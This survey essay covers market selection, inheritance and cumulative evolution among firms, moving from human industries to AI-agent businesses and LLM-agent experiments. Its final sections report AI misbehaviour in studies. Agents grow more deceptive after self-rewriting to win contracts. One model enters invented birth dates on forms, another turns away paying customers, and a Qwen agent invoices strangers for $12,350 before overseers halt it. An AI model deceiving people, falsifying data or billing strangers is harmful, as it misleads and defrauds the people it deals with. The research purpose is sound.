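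Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, studied industries for which they could observe prices and quantities separately. Efficient producers tended to charge less, as in the example, while producers with high revenue productivity tended to charge more. Efficiency and strong demand each helped a producer survive, and earlier studies had understated both effects by combining them. The market sorts by profit, which a firm can earn from loyal customers or a good location as well as from efficiency. Sorting may therefore look weaker in the American figures than it is, because they measure the wrong trait.

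Even so, several European studies find that better firms do not grow much faster. *Corporate performances and market selection* (Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, 2010) followed large panels of Italian and French industrial firms. More efficient firms earned persistently higher profits, but in both countries and across industries, growth had little or no relation to productivity or profitability. *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2013) compared manufacturing in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. In all four countries, learning within firms contributed more to productivity than selection did. A firm's growth depended only weakly on its relative productivity, though more on recent changes than on the level. The link was stronger for small and medium-sized firms.

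These results concern the between term, through which a trait could spread without copying. *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'* (Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri, 2017) examined closure in a representative cohort of new independent firms in the United States. More productive firms were more likely to survive, while relative profitability had no significant effect. The lack of a profitability effect seems to conflict with the finding that markets sort by profit, but a young firm's profit in a particular year may be a poor measure of the strength of its business. Together, productivity and profitability explained only a modest part of the variation in exit. Selection through growth was stronger in services, low-tech industries and less concentrated markets, and a bookkeeping business run by AI agents could easily be in all three.

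### Firms that close too early

A plant's productivity before it closes may be a poor predictor of what it would have achieved later. The daily decisions that keep a firm open or close it, such as a customer's choice of supplier, depend on current and past performance. Levinthal and Posen (2007), in *Myopia of Selection*, used a simulation to study how often a market that selects firms this way removes the wrong ones.

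Each of 200 firms makes 20 yes-or-no decisions, ten in each of two departments, such as research and marketing. The value of a decision depends on seven others, five in the same department and two in the other one, so changing one decision can spoil several that used to work. Firms start at random and try to improve by altering one decision at a time. They get two attempts per period for 100 periods, and no new firms enter. In each period, a firm's chance of survival is

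(its performance / the best firm's performance)^Z

where a larger Z makes the market harsher.

The firms differ in how they search for improvements. Blind firms have to carry out a change to learn whether it helps, and reverse it if it doesn't. Integrated firms can evaluate a change in advance by its effect on the whole firm. Parallel firms also evaluate changes in advance, but each department considers only its own results. Sequential firms do the same, except that the second department makes no changes until period 30. If no firm ever fails, all four methods eventually lead to the same average performance, 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1.

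Levinthal and Posen counted a survivor as an error if it would not have ranked among the best firms at the end. In a harsh market, which leaves about ten of the 200 firms, 65% of the survivors were errors when the firms were integrated, 66% when parallel, 71% when blind and 77% when sequential. Choosing ten firms by lottery would give an error rate of 95%, so the market did much better than chance. In a mild market, where about half the firms survived, around 40% of the blind survivors were errors, compared with 49% for a lottery. Milder selection makes fewer mistakes, as Levinthal and Posen conclude, but it also improves less on chance.

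The errors occur because early performance is a poor guide to later performance. The correlation between a firm's performance in period 15 and in period 100 was 0.52 for integrated firms, 0.36 for blind ones and 0.27 for sequential ones. Sequential firms improve quickly at first, but when the second department begins to change, much of what the first has learned stops working. By then the market has removed many firms for results that no longer matter. Basing survival on a longer record, the past twenty periods of performance, made errors slightly rarer among blind firms but more common among the others.

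Levinthal and Posen also made blind and integrated firms compete. In a harsh market that began with equal numbers of each, 63% of the survivors were integrated, although the two types do equally well in the long run if none fails. Firms that improved steadily were more likely to survive. A firm with poor prospects, however, can gain from erratic results, because they make its weakness harder to detect.

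This simulation has a stable environment, so its error rates are not estimates for any real industry. But the American factory records contain a similar pattern. Among plants that opened between 1972 and 1977, those that would close by 1987 were 2.4% less productive in 1977 than established plants, by the multifactor measure. Those that would survive were 1.7% less productive, a difference small enough to be chance. By 1987 the survivors were 1.8% more productive than established plants. Nobody can know whether the closed plants would have improved as much. Output per hour was a clearer early sign, since the plants that would close were about 17% behind established plants and the future survivors only 6%.

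### Whether firms have offspring

Census takers do not record whose methods a new plant uses, so the productivity studies do not show whether new plants inherit methods from older ones. Philosophers and management scholars have debated inheritance among organizations when discussing organizational ecology, a field Michael Hannan and John Freeman founded in the 1970s. Organizational ecologists explain the mix of organizations in a society by the rates at which different kinds open and close. They assume that an existing organization can change little and present their theory as Darwinian.

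Reydon and Scholz (2014), in *Darwinism and Organizational Ecology*, repeat their 2009 argument against this label. Organizational ecologists define a population as all the organizations that share a certain form, so an organization that develops a new form leaves the population, and the population can never evolve into something else. Biologists define populations by ancestry, so a descendant belongs however different it has become. Reydon and Scholz add that successful organizations don't "breed true" or even breed at all.

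Dollimore (2013), in *Untangling the Conceptual Issues Raised in Reydon and Scholz's Critique*, accepts the objection to defining populations by form and agrees that organizational ecology lacks a mechanism of inheritance. Dollimore concludes that the theory is incomplete but could be repaired using the philosopher David Hull's distinction between replicators, which pass on their structure in copies, and interactors, the cohesive wholes whose success or failure determines which replicators spread. Genes and organisms play these roles in biology, and routines and firms would play them in business.

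Reydon and Scholz grant that firms may copy routines, but they object that routines can pass between any two firms and that nothing directs them to new firms of the same kind. Hodgson supports the Darwinian side, but in *Understanding Organizational Evolution* he makes a related distinction between inheritance and contagion, noting that a dog that gives its fleas to another dog has not become its parent. Dollimore replied in a second article, also called *Darwinism and Organizational Ecology* (2013), with examples of firms that do have offspring. Employees leave to found competitors and take routines with them, and in the hard disk industry the know-how they brought affected whether the new firms survived. Franchise owners copy a parent's business formula as exactly as they can.

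Both sides agree that organizational ecology, as Hannan and Freeman wrote it, does not explain where founders get their designs. It describes a population in which some firms survive and new firms replace those that fail. Whether to call that Darwinian is mostly a question of terminology, like the earlier question of whether culling counts as natural selection.

The factual disagreement matters more. Spin-offs and franchises refute the claim that organizations never reproduce, but these examples don't establish how many new firms have a parent or how closely they resemble it. To find out, researchers would have to compare parent-offspring pairs with randomly chosen pairs of firms in each industry. Reydon and Scholz are also right that the source of routines matters. If new firms pick up routines from anywhere, they will resemble the industry as a whole more than any one parent, which will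 dilute the advantage of successful firms before the next round of failures.

### What carries over to AI-run firms

Evidence from human firms suggests that failure removes weaker firms, but slowly and with many errors. In American manufacturing, a decade of closures raised productivity by only about 0.7 percentage points, because the businesses that closed accounted for 22% of output and were only 3% less productive.

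Both the share and the gap could be very different for AI-run firms. A firm made up mostly of instructions and a rented model may be much quicker to open and close than a factory. If firms with 22% of output closed every year and the gap stayed at 3%, sorting would add about 7 points in a decade. But the gap may be smaller, because firms that rent the same model and follow similar instructions may differ less than factories do. Sorting also uses up the differences between firms unless new ones arise, as the previous section showed.

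Change within firms may also be much faster when AI runs them, because an owner could rewrite the instructions for all their firms in an afternoon. Change within firms already outweighed selection in the American figures. If a supplier replaces the underlying model, a firm's past results may become as uninformative as those of the sequential firms after period 30.

There is less evidence on which traits selection favors. These studies measured productivity, prices and profits, but not caution, honesty or willingness to be shut down. If such a trait affects survival only by making a firm somewhat more or less productive, sorting on it should be weaker than sorting on productivity, which itself explains only a modest part of which firms close. Sorting could be much stronger on a trait that directly affects whether an owner can close the firm, but the studies of human firms don't estimate how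 strong.

Inheritance should be easier to study in AI-run firms than it was in factories. Their instructions are text, so an owner who opens a new firm can record which existing firm's instructions it started from. With such records, researchers could match new firms to their parents and work out how much of the entry term is due to selection.

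## What reproduction with inheritance adds

An owner who can record which firm supplied a new firm's instructions can also choose which firm supplies them. In the earlier population of 1,000 firms, 10 have a useful trait and a 95% chance of surviving each year, while the other 990 have an 80% chance. This time, the owners replace every failed firm with an exact copy of a randomly chosen survivor.

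### Copying keeps the population full

Random picking does not change the trait's share after each year's failures. The trait therefore reaches half the population after 26.7 years, as in the closed cohort. To reach 99%, its odds must grow 99-fold again, which takes another 26.7 years. The number of firms differs from that in the closed cohort. The table gives the expected number of firms with the trait out of all open firms.

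| Year | No new firms | 1% of founders choose the trait | Owners copy survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 |
| 27 | 2.5 of 4.9 | 32 of 1,000 | 511 of 1,000 |
| 54 | 0.6 of 0.6 | 37 of 1,000 | 991 of 1,000 |

Copying also protects the trait from bad luck. In the closed cohort, the chance that all ten firms with the trait would be gone by year 27 was one in eighteen. With copying, the chance that the trait ever dies out is about one in two million, because a firm that lasts a few years soon has copies, and all of those would have to fail too. Even a single firm with the trait at the start would have about a 77% chance of founding a line that takes over the industry.

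Faithful copying only adds more firms of the existing kinds. After 54 years, nearly every firm has the same 95% chance of surviving the year that the best firms had at the start, and improvement stops. Each firm is still a copy of one of the original 1,000, so the ten-bit limit still holds.

Imperfect copying removes that limit. An altered copy can differ from every earlier firm and still keep most of what helped its parent survive. Hodgson and Knudsen argue that generative selection can in principle go on indefinitely because copying errors and mixtures of several sources keep supplying new variants.

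In the earlier example of 40 yes-or-no questions, the last of the 1,000 firms typically had 30 right answers. If its owner makes a copy with one randomly chosen answer changed, the copy has a one-in-four chance of being better. An owner who keeps the better of the two firms each time and tries again will need about 117 copies, on average, to get all 40 right (40/10 + 40/9 + … + 40/1). Without copying, it would take about a trillion random founders.

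### Twenty features that must all be right

The 117 copies are enough only because each right answer helps by itself. Some designs are worth little until they are complete. For example, giving customers long credit may ruin a firm that doesn't check whether they can pay, but those checks waste money at a firm that gives no credit.

Suppose a design has 20 yes-or-no features and works only if all of them are right. A founder who chooses each feature at random has a one in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of getting all 20 right. Among 1,000 such firms, the chance that at least one has the working design is about one in a thousand, and survival sorting cannot favour a design that no firm has. If founders opened 200 random firms a year, they would produce a working design about once every 5,200 years.

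If partial sets do help, so that 12 right features are better than 11, cumulative selection can assemble the design one feature at a time. The best of 1,000 random firms will typically have 17 right, and about 37 altered copies would then be enough to find the last three. This assumes that the owner can tell at once which firm is better. If only bankruptcy removes the worse firms, each step is slow. If one improved copy has a 95% survival rate and the other 999 firms have an 80% rate, the improved design would take about 40 years to spread to half the population.

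Dawkins illustrated cumulative selection in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) with a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel". The line has 28 characters, so a monkey typing at random on a keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar has about one chance in 10⁴⁰ of producing it. This is single-step selection, in which every attempt starts from scratch. Dawkins then wrote a program that began with a random string, copied it many times with occasional errors, and bred the next generation from the copy closest to the line. Three runs reached the line in 43, 64 and 41 generations. In the measure used earlier, specifying the line takes 133 bits, and a choice among 1,000 firms supplies at most ten bits.

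Dawkins warned that the program is misleading in one important way, because it compares every string with a fixed, distant target. Evolution has no target, and only survival and reproduction count in each generation. The fixed target also builds in the assumption that partial sets help, since a string with 14 correct letters scores better than one with 13, although both are gibberish. A program that rewarded only the complete line would do about as badly as the monkey.

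Some critics of Darwin have claimed that real adaptations are like that. *The Blind Watchmaker* quotes C. E. Raven on cuckoos, which lay their eggs in other birds' nests and whose chicks throw out the host's own young. Raven thought each of these habits was useless without the rest, so that all of them would have had to appear at once. Dawkins replies that a rudimentary version of such a system is better than none, just as half an eye can at least detect the direction of a predator. He may well be right about cuckoos and eyes, but whether a rudimentary version of a business practice is better than none has to be checked case by case.

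Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated a case in which partial sets were useless by design. Each organism had a neural network with 20 possible connections, controlled by 20 genes, and only one exact arrangement brought any benefit. When the genes fixed every connection, the population never found that arrangement.

In another version, a gene could leave its connection open as a switch. Each organism tried random switch settings throughout its life and stopped if it found the right arrangement. An organism with ten correct genes and ten switches needs about 1,000 tries on average, while one with 15 correct genes and five switches needs only 32. Partial sets of correct genes now had value because they shortened the search, and the population found the arrangement after producing far fewer than a million organisms. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well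 as learning*, a commentary on the experiment, likewise describes learning as giving value to a subset of genes that would otherwise be useless. Offspring did not inherit what their parents had learned, only the genes that had made the learning easier.

Hinton and Nowlan call their example extreme and unrealistic, and say this effect matters little wherever partial sets already help. But AI agents can run many experiments quickly. If a firm's agents can try hundreds of combinations before the money runs out, a half-right set of instructions may be worth copying even when it would be useless to a firm that never experimented.

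### How much of a gain gets passed on

Animal and plant breeders have a formula for how far inheritance carries a gain into the next generation:

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is the difference between the average of the members that go on to breed and the average of the whole population before selection. R, the response, is the change in the average from one generation to the next. The heritability, h², is the fraction of the parents' difference from the average that reappears in their offspring. (The square is a historical convention, and nothing needs to be squared.)

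*Case Studies in Evolutionary Ecology* (Stratton 2008) applies the formula to finches on Daphne Island in the Galápagos. A drought in 1977 left mostly large, hard seeds, which birds with small beaks could not crack. In Stratton's table, 90 of 751 birds survived. The average beak depth was 9.31 mm before the drought and 9.84 mm among the survivors, so S was 0.53 mm. Measurements of parents and offspring had given a heritability of 0.78. The formula predicts a response of 0.41 mm, which would bring the next generation's average to 9.72 mm. The offspring averaged 9.70 mm.

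The drought by itself was survival sorting, and the 0.53 mm would have been the whole effect if the birds had never bred. If they had bred but beak depth had not been heritable, the next generation would have gone back to 9.31 mm. As Walsh (2016) points out in lecture notes, a trait with a heritability near zero shows almost no response to selection, however strong.

When heritability (h²) and the selection differential (S) stay the same, the average moves by nh²S over n generations. LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* describes an Illinois field experiment in which plant breeders have selected corn for oil content for more than a century. The average rose from 4.7% in 1896 to 22.1% in 2004, far above the range of the original plants. Survival sorting alone could not have moved the average beyond that range. The breeders applied the same pressure year after year, which rarely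 happens in the wild, and selection on the Daphne finches, for example, has changed direction several times.

The breeder's equation needs two changes to fit firms. First, it must apply copying losses only to new firms, because surviving firms keep their traits in full, whereas finches and corn plants are replaced by their offspring. Second, the equation assumes that offspring fall part of the way back towards the latest average, which preserves earlier gains. Agents in a new firm might instead fall back towards a fixed default, such as the habits their model acquired in training, and each round of copying would then lose part of everything gained so far.

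Suppose all the firms are replaced in every generation, selection adds one month's costs to the average cash reserve each time, and copies keep a fraction c of the distance from the default. The gain G stops growing when c(G + 1) = G, which gives

G = c/(1 − c)

If copies keep half the distance from the default, the average reserve never gets more than one month above it. If they keep 90%, the limit is nine months. Selection can keep adding a month every generation only if copying loses nothing and the firms still differ.

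Poor copying does even more harm to a set of features that works only when complete. In the version of Hinton and Nowlan's simulation without learning, an organism with all 20 correct genes would usually have failed to pass on the full combination, because it would have mated with one that lacked it. On average it would have left fewer than one descendant with all 20, so the combination could not have spread even if it had arisen many times.

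The same test works for firms. Suppose complete firms, those with all 20 features, have a 95% chance of surviving the year and all others have an 80% chance. While complete firms are rare, there is about one vacancy for every four survivors, so each survivor is copied about 0.25 times a year. A complete firm leaves on average 0.95 × (1 + 0.25f) complete firms a year later, counting itself, where f is the chance that a copy has every feature right. That number exceeds 1 only if f is above 21%, which requires copying each feature with at least 92.5% accuracy.

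| Accuracy per feature | Chance that a copy keeps all 20 | Long-run share of complete firms |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% | 99% |
| 99% | 82% | 93% |
| 97% | 54% | 75% |
| 95% | 36% | 48% |
| 92% | 19% | 0% |

The shares leave out the rare errors that restore a missing feature. As copying accuracy falls from 95% to 92%, a design that half the industry had been using disappears, although it is still just as useful. Designs with more features need more accurate copying, and one with 200 features would need an accuracy of about 99.2%. These thresholds are fairly lenient because a surviving firm keeps its own set of features intact and has many years to produce one good copy.

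### Yudkowsky's case that corporations do not evolve

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used this kind of reasoning against a common view of business. He begins with Perry Metzger's remark that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competing actors can pass on characteristics. He then asks how much pressure there is, and lists seven conditions that together are enough to produce complex adaptations. The table compares these conditions with the population in which owners make exact copies of survivors.

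| Yudkowsky's condition | The 1,000 firms with exact copying |
|---|---|
| The entities replicate | Met |
| Their characteristics vary substantially | Met at first, but 99% are alike by year 54 |
| Their rates of reproduction vary substantially | Met: 95% survive in one group and 80% in the other |
| Characteristics and reproduction stay correlated | Met by assumption |
| Characteristics are inherited faithfully over many generations | Met |
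| Newborns often make up a significant part of the population | Met: a fifth in the first year, falling to a twentieth |
| All of this lasts through many rounds | Not met, because the firms stop differing |

Yudkowsky counts generations by adding up the fraction of the population that is newly created. Owners in the example open about 6,800 firms in 54 years, or not quite seven generations. That is enough for one simple and very useful trait to take over, but too few for a complex design to form. Exact copying also produces no new variants from which to build one.

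Human corporations compete, sometimes die and occasionally spin off new ones. In Yudkowsky's view, they mainly lack faithful inheritance, because much of a corporation's character comes from its leading officers, who cannot be copied. If a firm hardly resembles its great-great-grandparent, selection more than four generations ago has left no trace. By contrast, DNA copying makes about one error per hundred million letters in each generation, so a given letter has a 99% chance of lasting a million generations unchanged. A gene with a 3% advantage needs 768 generations to spread, and only then can selection favour another gene that depends on it. Even if corporations copied themselves perfectly, Yudkowsky reckons they would have had at most ten generations so far.

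Yudkowsky grants that bankruptcy removes incompetent firms, but compares this to the way stars are sorted by survival. A star that explodes soon after it forms is less likely to be visible at any given time, so the stars we see are a sorted sample. But nothing copies a long-lived star's features onto new stars, and astronomers do not expect to find intricate internal machinery that keeps stars burning. In the terms used here, the stars are a refilled population without inheritance. One commenter asked about the heavy elements that later stars receive from earlier ones. These elements come from many stars mixed together, so they do not make a new star resemble any particular long-lived one.

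Yudkowsky attributes the complex features of corporations to human intelligence. He argues that people propose designs that would take hundreds or thousands of bits to specify, and that whether the firm then went bankrupt contributes only "a handful of additional bits". The estimate is easy to check for a single firm. If 80% of an industry's firms survive each year, about 1.2% last for 20 years. Any design feature can be at most 87 times as common among these survivors as it was among new firms, which corresponds to 6.4 bits.

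The post also discusses the opposite problem, copying that is too accurate. Its example is nanodevices, microscopic machines that might one day copy themselves. Yudkowsky cites a proposal by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, to encrypt each machine's building instructions so that changing a single bit would scramble the whole set. Every new machine would get the original instructions, so a mistake in building one machine would not pass to the next, and there would be almost no variation to select from. An owner of AI-run firms could do something similar by starting each new firm from a locked master text instead of an existing firm's current files. A commenter doubted that people would keep to such a rule with nanodevices, because machines that cannot change are at a disadvantage when conditions change.

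### Practices that spread without offspring

Several commenters thought that Yudkowsky looked for inheritance in the wrong place. One argued that a company with a successful idea is likely to be copied by others, without anything like biological reproduction. Another replied that companies copy far less than people suppose. American manufacturers had decades to adopt the statistical quality control taught by W. Edwards Deming, and few did. The first commenter then softened "likely" to "conceivably could be", but maintained that ideas can spread without reproduction.

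Another objection drew on Eric Beinhocker's *The Origin of Wealth*, which treats business plans, broadly defined, as what markets select. The commenter believed that these plans meet all of Yudkowsky's criteria. Someone replied that they probably fail on fidelity, since people's concepts are fuzzy and vary from person to person. Another commenter listed what companies pass on to one another, including employees, methods, documents and computer programs, and noted that much of it is digital. On this view, corporations evolve in the ordinary biological sense because the frequencies of these things change over time. Someone answered that this is only small-scale evolution and asked for a case in which it had produced a fundamentally new kind of organization.

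The commenters' main idea resembles Dollimore's view that routines are what gets copied and firms are their carriers. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), in *The Firm as an Interactor*, take the same view of routines, add personal habits, and explain why fidelity is low. People copy a habit indirectly, by imitating someone's behavior and gradually forming a habit of their own, which may rest on quite different thinking. They can also copy whatever the first person happened to add.

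The objections refute the claim that business has no inheritance worth mentioning, but they are much weaker against Yudkowsky's estimate of how little bankruptcy contributes to complex designs. Refuting that estimate would take an example of an elaborate business practice that no one designed and that grew out of many small copying errors, each kept because the firms that had it did better. None of the commenters named one. A different objection is that a dangerous trait may be so simple that one round of selection is enough to spread it, in which case complexity might not matter even if the estimate is right.

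Firms run by AI agents would change the strongest part of the argument, because an owner cannot copy a chief executive but can copy an agent's instructions and memory files without error. The thousandth generation of copies can be as exact as the first. Rounds of selection could also be much shorter, as in the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues. The estimate of a handful of bits is less affected, because it depends on how many firms fail, not on how well the survivors are copied. If the owner or a language model intelligently rewrites the instructions for each new firm, most of the design may still come from the rewriting rather than from selection.

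## Experiments with AI agents and the record of AI-run businesses

In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, altered copies of successful agents replace bankrupt ones. The population changed a great deal in 25 rounds, but the results don't yet show how much of the change depended on inheritance.

### A market for arithmetic

Every agent used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its own system prompt (its standing instructions). In each round, all twenty agents in a run answered the same question, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

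In the accuracy market, a wrong answer also brought a fine of 500. In the token market, errors carried no fine, but each token of output (a word or piece of a word) cost one unit. When an agent's balance fell below zero, it left the market, and Claude wrote a prompt for its replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors "with variation". In a neutral condition without money, two randomly chosen agents left each round, and their replacements received rewritten versions of randomly chosen agents' prompts. Each condition had ten runs.

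The agents had no information about the payment rule, kept no memory between rounds and got no feedback. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the market either, so planning cannot explain the results.

| | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
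| New agents per run | 19 | 49 | 48 |
| Original lines left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Largest line's share of final agents | 47% | 93% | 32% |

A line here is one of the original twenty agents and all its descendants. Late prompts in the accuracy market contained advice such as "Double-check your calculations", while one in the token market began "You are a silent calculator".

The payment rules determine how long an agent can last. In the accuracy market, an agent breaks even if it gets 80% of its answers right. One that gets 37% right loses 215 units in an average round and lasts between five and six rounds. In the token market, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens per answer, and one that uses 309 goes bankrupt after five rounds. The token market had not settled by the last round of the experiment, when the average agent still used 160 tokens per answer and so was losing 60 units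 a round.

The neutral condition tests for bias in the rewriting. If Claude tends to make any prompt more careful, accuracy will rise even when nobody selects for it. Accuracy rose by 29 points, but with ten runs and a correction for multiple tests the rise was not significant (p = 0.117), and Pilgrim and colleagues say they cannot rule out some bias. The neutral runs had about two and a half times as many rewrites as the accuracy market. If the bias grows in proportion to rewrites, it would account for roughly 11 of the 57 points gained in the accuracy market. In the token market, the bias would have worked against the result, so the fall to 10% is stronger evidence of selection.

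### A trait that nobody priced

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, even though none of the market's rules concerned accuracy. Language models do long multiplication much better when they write out the steps, which uses more tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82.

Agents that used few tokens had more successors but were usually wrong, so the covariance between success and accuracy was negative. Biologists call traits that vary together in this way correlated traits. Selection on one changes the other because the covariance in the Price equation is the same whether or not a trait caused the success. This would also happen in a closed cohort, where a dangerous trait could become common only because it occurred alongside a profitable one.

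The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.82 in all three conditions, so it seems to come from the model and not from either market. It should also have raised token use in the accuracy market, where tokens were free. Token use there rose to 443, but this was not significantly different from the 383 reached in the neutral condition. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore attribute three of the four changes to selection and leave open whether selection caused the rise in token use in the accuracy market.

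### The missing control

Both markets remove failures and copy successes. In the neutral condition, removal and copying are both random, so a comparison with it can show that something besides rewriting had an effect, but not whether the effect came from removal or copying.

One more condition would separate the effect of failure from the effect of copying. The program would remove bankrupt agents as before, but it would create every replacement by rewriting the original one-line prompt, so replacements would inherit nothing from the survivors. If accuracy still rose to about 94%, failure alone would be enough to explain the earlier result. If it stayed near 37%, the earlier rise would require copying.

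The published averages fit both outcomes. Suppose 30% of rewrites of the original prompt lead the model to show its working and get 95% of answers right, while the other 70% get 12% right. The average is then 37%, as in the experiment. The accurate agents almost never go bankrupt, and the others last about three and a half rounds. Each vacancy has a 30% chance of going to an accurate agent, which then stays. By round 25, about 93% of the agents are accurate, and the population gets 89% of its answers right without any inheritance.

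Suppose instead that every rewrite of the original prompt gives an agent the same 37% chance of answering correctly. Some agents will outlast others through luck, but accuracy will stay at 37% however many go bankrupt. The rise to 94% must then have come from altered copies.

Even where sorting alone can achieve the same result, copying achieves it with fewer bankruptcies. In the example with two kinds of agents, the sorting-only condition would need about 42 bankruptcies per run, while the real accuracy market had about 19. A comparison should therefore count bankruptcies as well as correct answers.

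Much of this can be checked without a new experiment, because Pilgrim and colleagues have published their code, prompts and transcripts. The first twenty agents in every run, 600 in total, were rewrites of the original prompt, so they are a sample of the newcomers that the missing condition would use. The 200 in the neutral condition are especially useful because they left at random, after about nine answers on average, rather than because they did badly. Agents have no memory and never interact, so a researcher could simulate the market by drawing agents from this pool, applying the fines to their recorded answers and replacing each bankrupt agent with another draw. Running the missing condition properly would take 5,000 more answers.

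In an average run of the accuracy market, about 15 of the 20 original lines died out. A line can die out only if its original agent goes bankrupt, and there were only about 19 bankruptcies per run, so at least four in five of them removed original agents. Most of the copies that replaced them survived. By Yudkowsky's method of counting, the whole run lasted 0.9 generations, which left little time for one improvement to build on another. Accuracy rose mainly because the market removed weak originals once and replaced them with copies of strong ones.

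The token market went through 2.4 generations, and in eight of its ten runs every final agent descended from a single original. Cumulative selection therefore had more opportunity to occur, but a single frugal original that spread unchanged would produce the same lineage count. A researcher could test for this by comparing the final agents' token use with that of the original they came from. Similar use would mean that copying only spread a prompt that existed at the start, while far lower use by the descendants would mean that useful alterations had accumulated.

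The transcripts also make it possible to split the change in average accuracy using the Price equation. An agent's number of successors is its own survival (1 or 0) plus the number of copies made from it, so the covariance between number of successors and accuracy divides into a part due to bankruptcy and a part due to the choice of parents. The rest of the change is due to rewriting. This split would describe the runs exactly, but it can't fully replace the missing condition, because copying had already changed the population in which later bankruptcies occurred.

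### Advice to successors and self-rewriting

An earlier experiment also combined removal with inheritance. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had twelve agents play a game in which a donor gives up some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. After twelve rounds, the six richest agents stayed and six new ones replaced the rest. Each new agent read the strategies and scores of all six survivors, then wrote its own strategy. Vallinder and Hughes did five runs of ten generations with each of three models.

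Only agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became reliably more generous on average, and even they did not in two of five runs. The first generation donated 44% and 47% of its resources in those two runs, and 50% to 54% in the other three. Agents built on GPT-4o became less generous in all five of their runs.

These results are hard to interpret, partly because each newcomer learned from all six survivors at once, so it had no particular parent and would tend to resemble the group. The agents also knew that the best half would survive, so they could plan for it. Vallinder and Hughes note that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, which suggests that the model's existing tendencies, rather than selection, may have caused part of the rise. They had no neutral condition to test this.

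The agents' strategies did become more elaborate. One tenth-generation Claude strategy had a weighted formula for each donation and a rule to give more in the last 14% of rounds. The agents could not apply that rule because they never knew how many rounds there would be, which shows that copied instructions can accumulate complexity that is not an adaptation.

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents that bid for contracts in 50 scenarios, while an auditor model that knew their true abilities counted false claims. After one session, each agent reflected on what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. Despite the paper's title, the experiment involved neither survival sorting nor inheritance between agents, since no agent left and none had offspring. Each agent's only successor was itself, so the selection term in the Price equation is zero and all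 the change is in the transmission term.

When the instructions did not mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48% after the rewrite, and the share of its conversational turns containing a deceptive claim rose from 64% to 78%. From the start, between 84% and 94% of sessions included at least one falsehood. Deception was not the only way to win. Gemini won every contract after a rewrite that steered it towards honesty, although the auditor still counted more than five deceptive claims per session.

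Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which normally means a strategy that rare alternatives cannot displace once it is common. Testing that claim would require a population in which strategies spread or disappear. One round of self-rewriting can show only that these agents became more deceptive when they tried to win.

Other studies isolate other parts of the process. In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024), agents rewrite stories from their neighbours and nobody selects among them, much as in the neutral condition. *The View from Nowhere* (2026) describes coding agents that improve by modifying copies of earlier versions. Older versions stay available as parents, so the population grows, and selection happens through the choice of parents, not through versions failing.

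| Study | Who leaves | Where new instructions come from | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues, both markets | Bankrupt agents | An altered copy of one successful agent's prompt | Sorting and inheritance together |
| Pilgrim and colleagues, neutral condition | Agents picked at random | An altered copy of a random agent's prompt | Inheritance without selection |
| Vallinder and Hughes | The poorer half | The advice of all survivors | Sorting with blended inheritance, plus planning |
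| Ying and colleagues | Nobody | The agent's own earlier instructions | Self-modification |
| *The View from Nowhere* | Nobody | Modified versions of chosen earlier agents | Inheritance with selection of parents |
| The missing control | Bankrupt agents | An altered copy of the original prompt | Survival sorting alone |

### Real businesses run by AI agents

No group of real AI-run businesses documented by early December 2026 has enough foundings, closures and recorded differences to measure sorting by survival or cumulative selection. Even a strong effect takes many firms to detect. If 95% of firms with a trait survive a year and 80% of the others do, a study would need about 150 firms, half of them with the trait, to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. About 19 of those firms would close during the year.

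The best record of differences among AI-run businesses comes from *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test in which the San Francisco startup Andon Labs puts AI agents in charge of real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece on November 30, 2026, and ran them for 77 hours. All 15 lost money, but the largest loss was $503, so none went bankrupt and there was no sorting by survival to observe.

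The models did differ in caution and honesty, the kind of difference missing from the factory records. GPT-6.2 Astra spent little on advertising, turned away paying customers and sold nothing. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do. With only three models, these differences can't be separated from everything else that distinguishes one model from another.

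The losses also suggest which businesses would have lasted longest. Same Day Funeral Programs made two sales worth $338 but lost $503 overall, and at that rate it would run out of money in about six days. Exhibit Volume sold nothing and lost $18, so its money would last about six months. Start-up costs make these projections rough, but businesses that do almost nothing could well take the longest to go bankrupt, unless their owners close them first because they aren't useful.

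In another test, human overseers stopped some of the businesses before they could go bankrupt. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven models that each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make money. None earned any revenue from customers. The lab halted the Qwen agent after it sent strangers invoices for $12,350, and the Grok agent after similar behaviour. If overseers consistently did this, they would be sorting against misconduct, the opposite of what people who worry about competition expect. The lab also paid about $2,800 for the agents' computing, or $400 per business. If the businesses had paid for it themselves, the average one would have been insolvent within three days.

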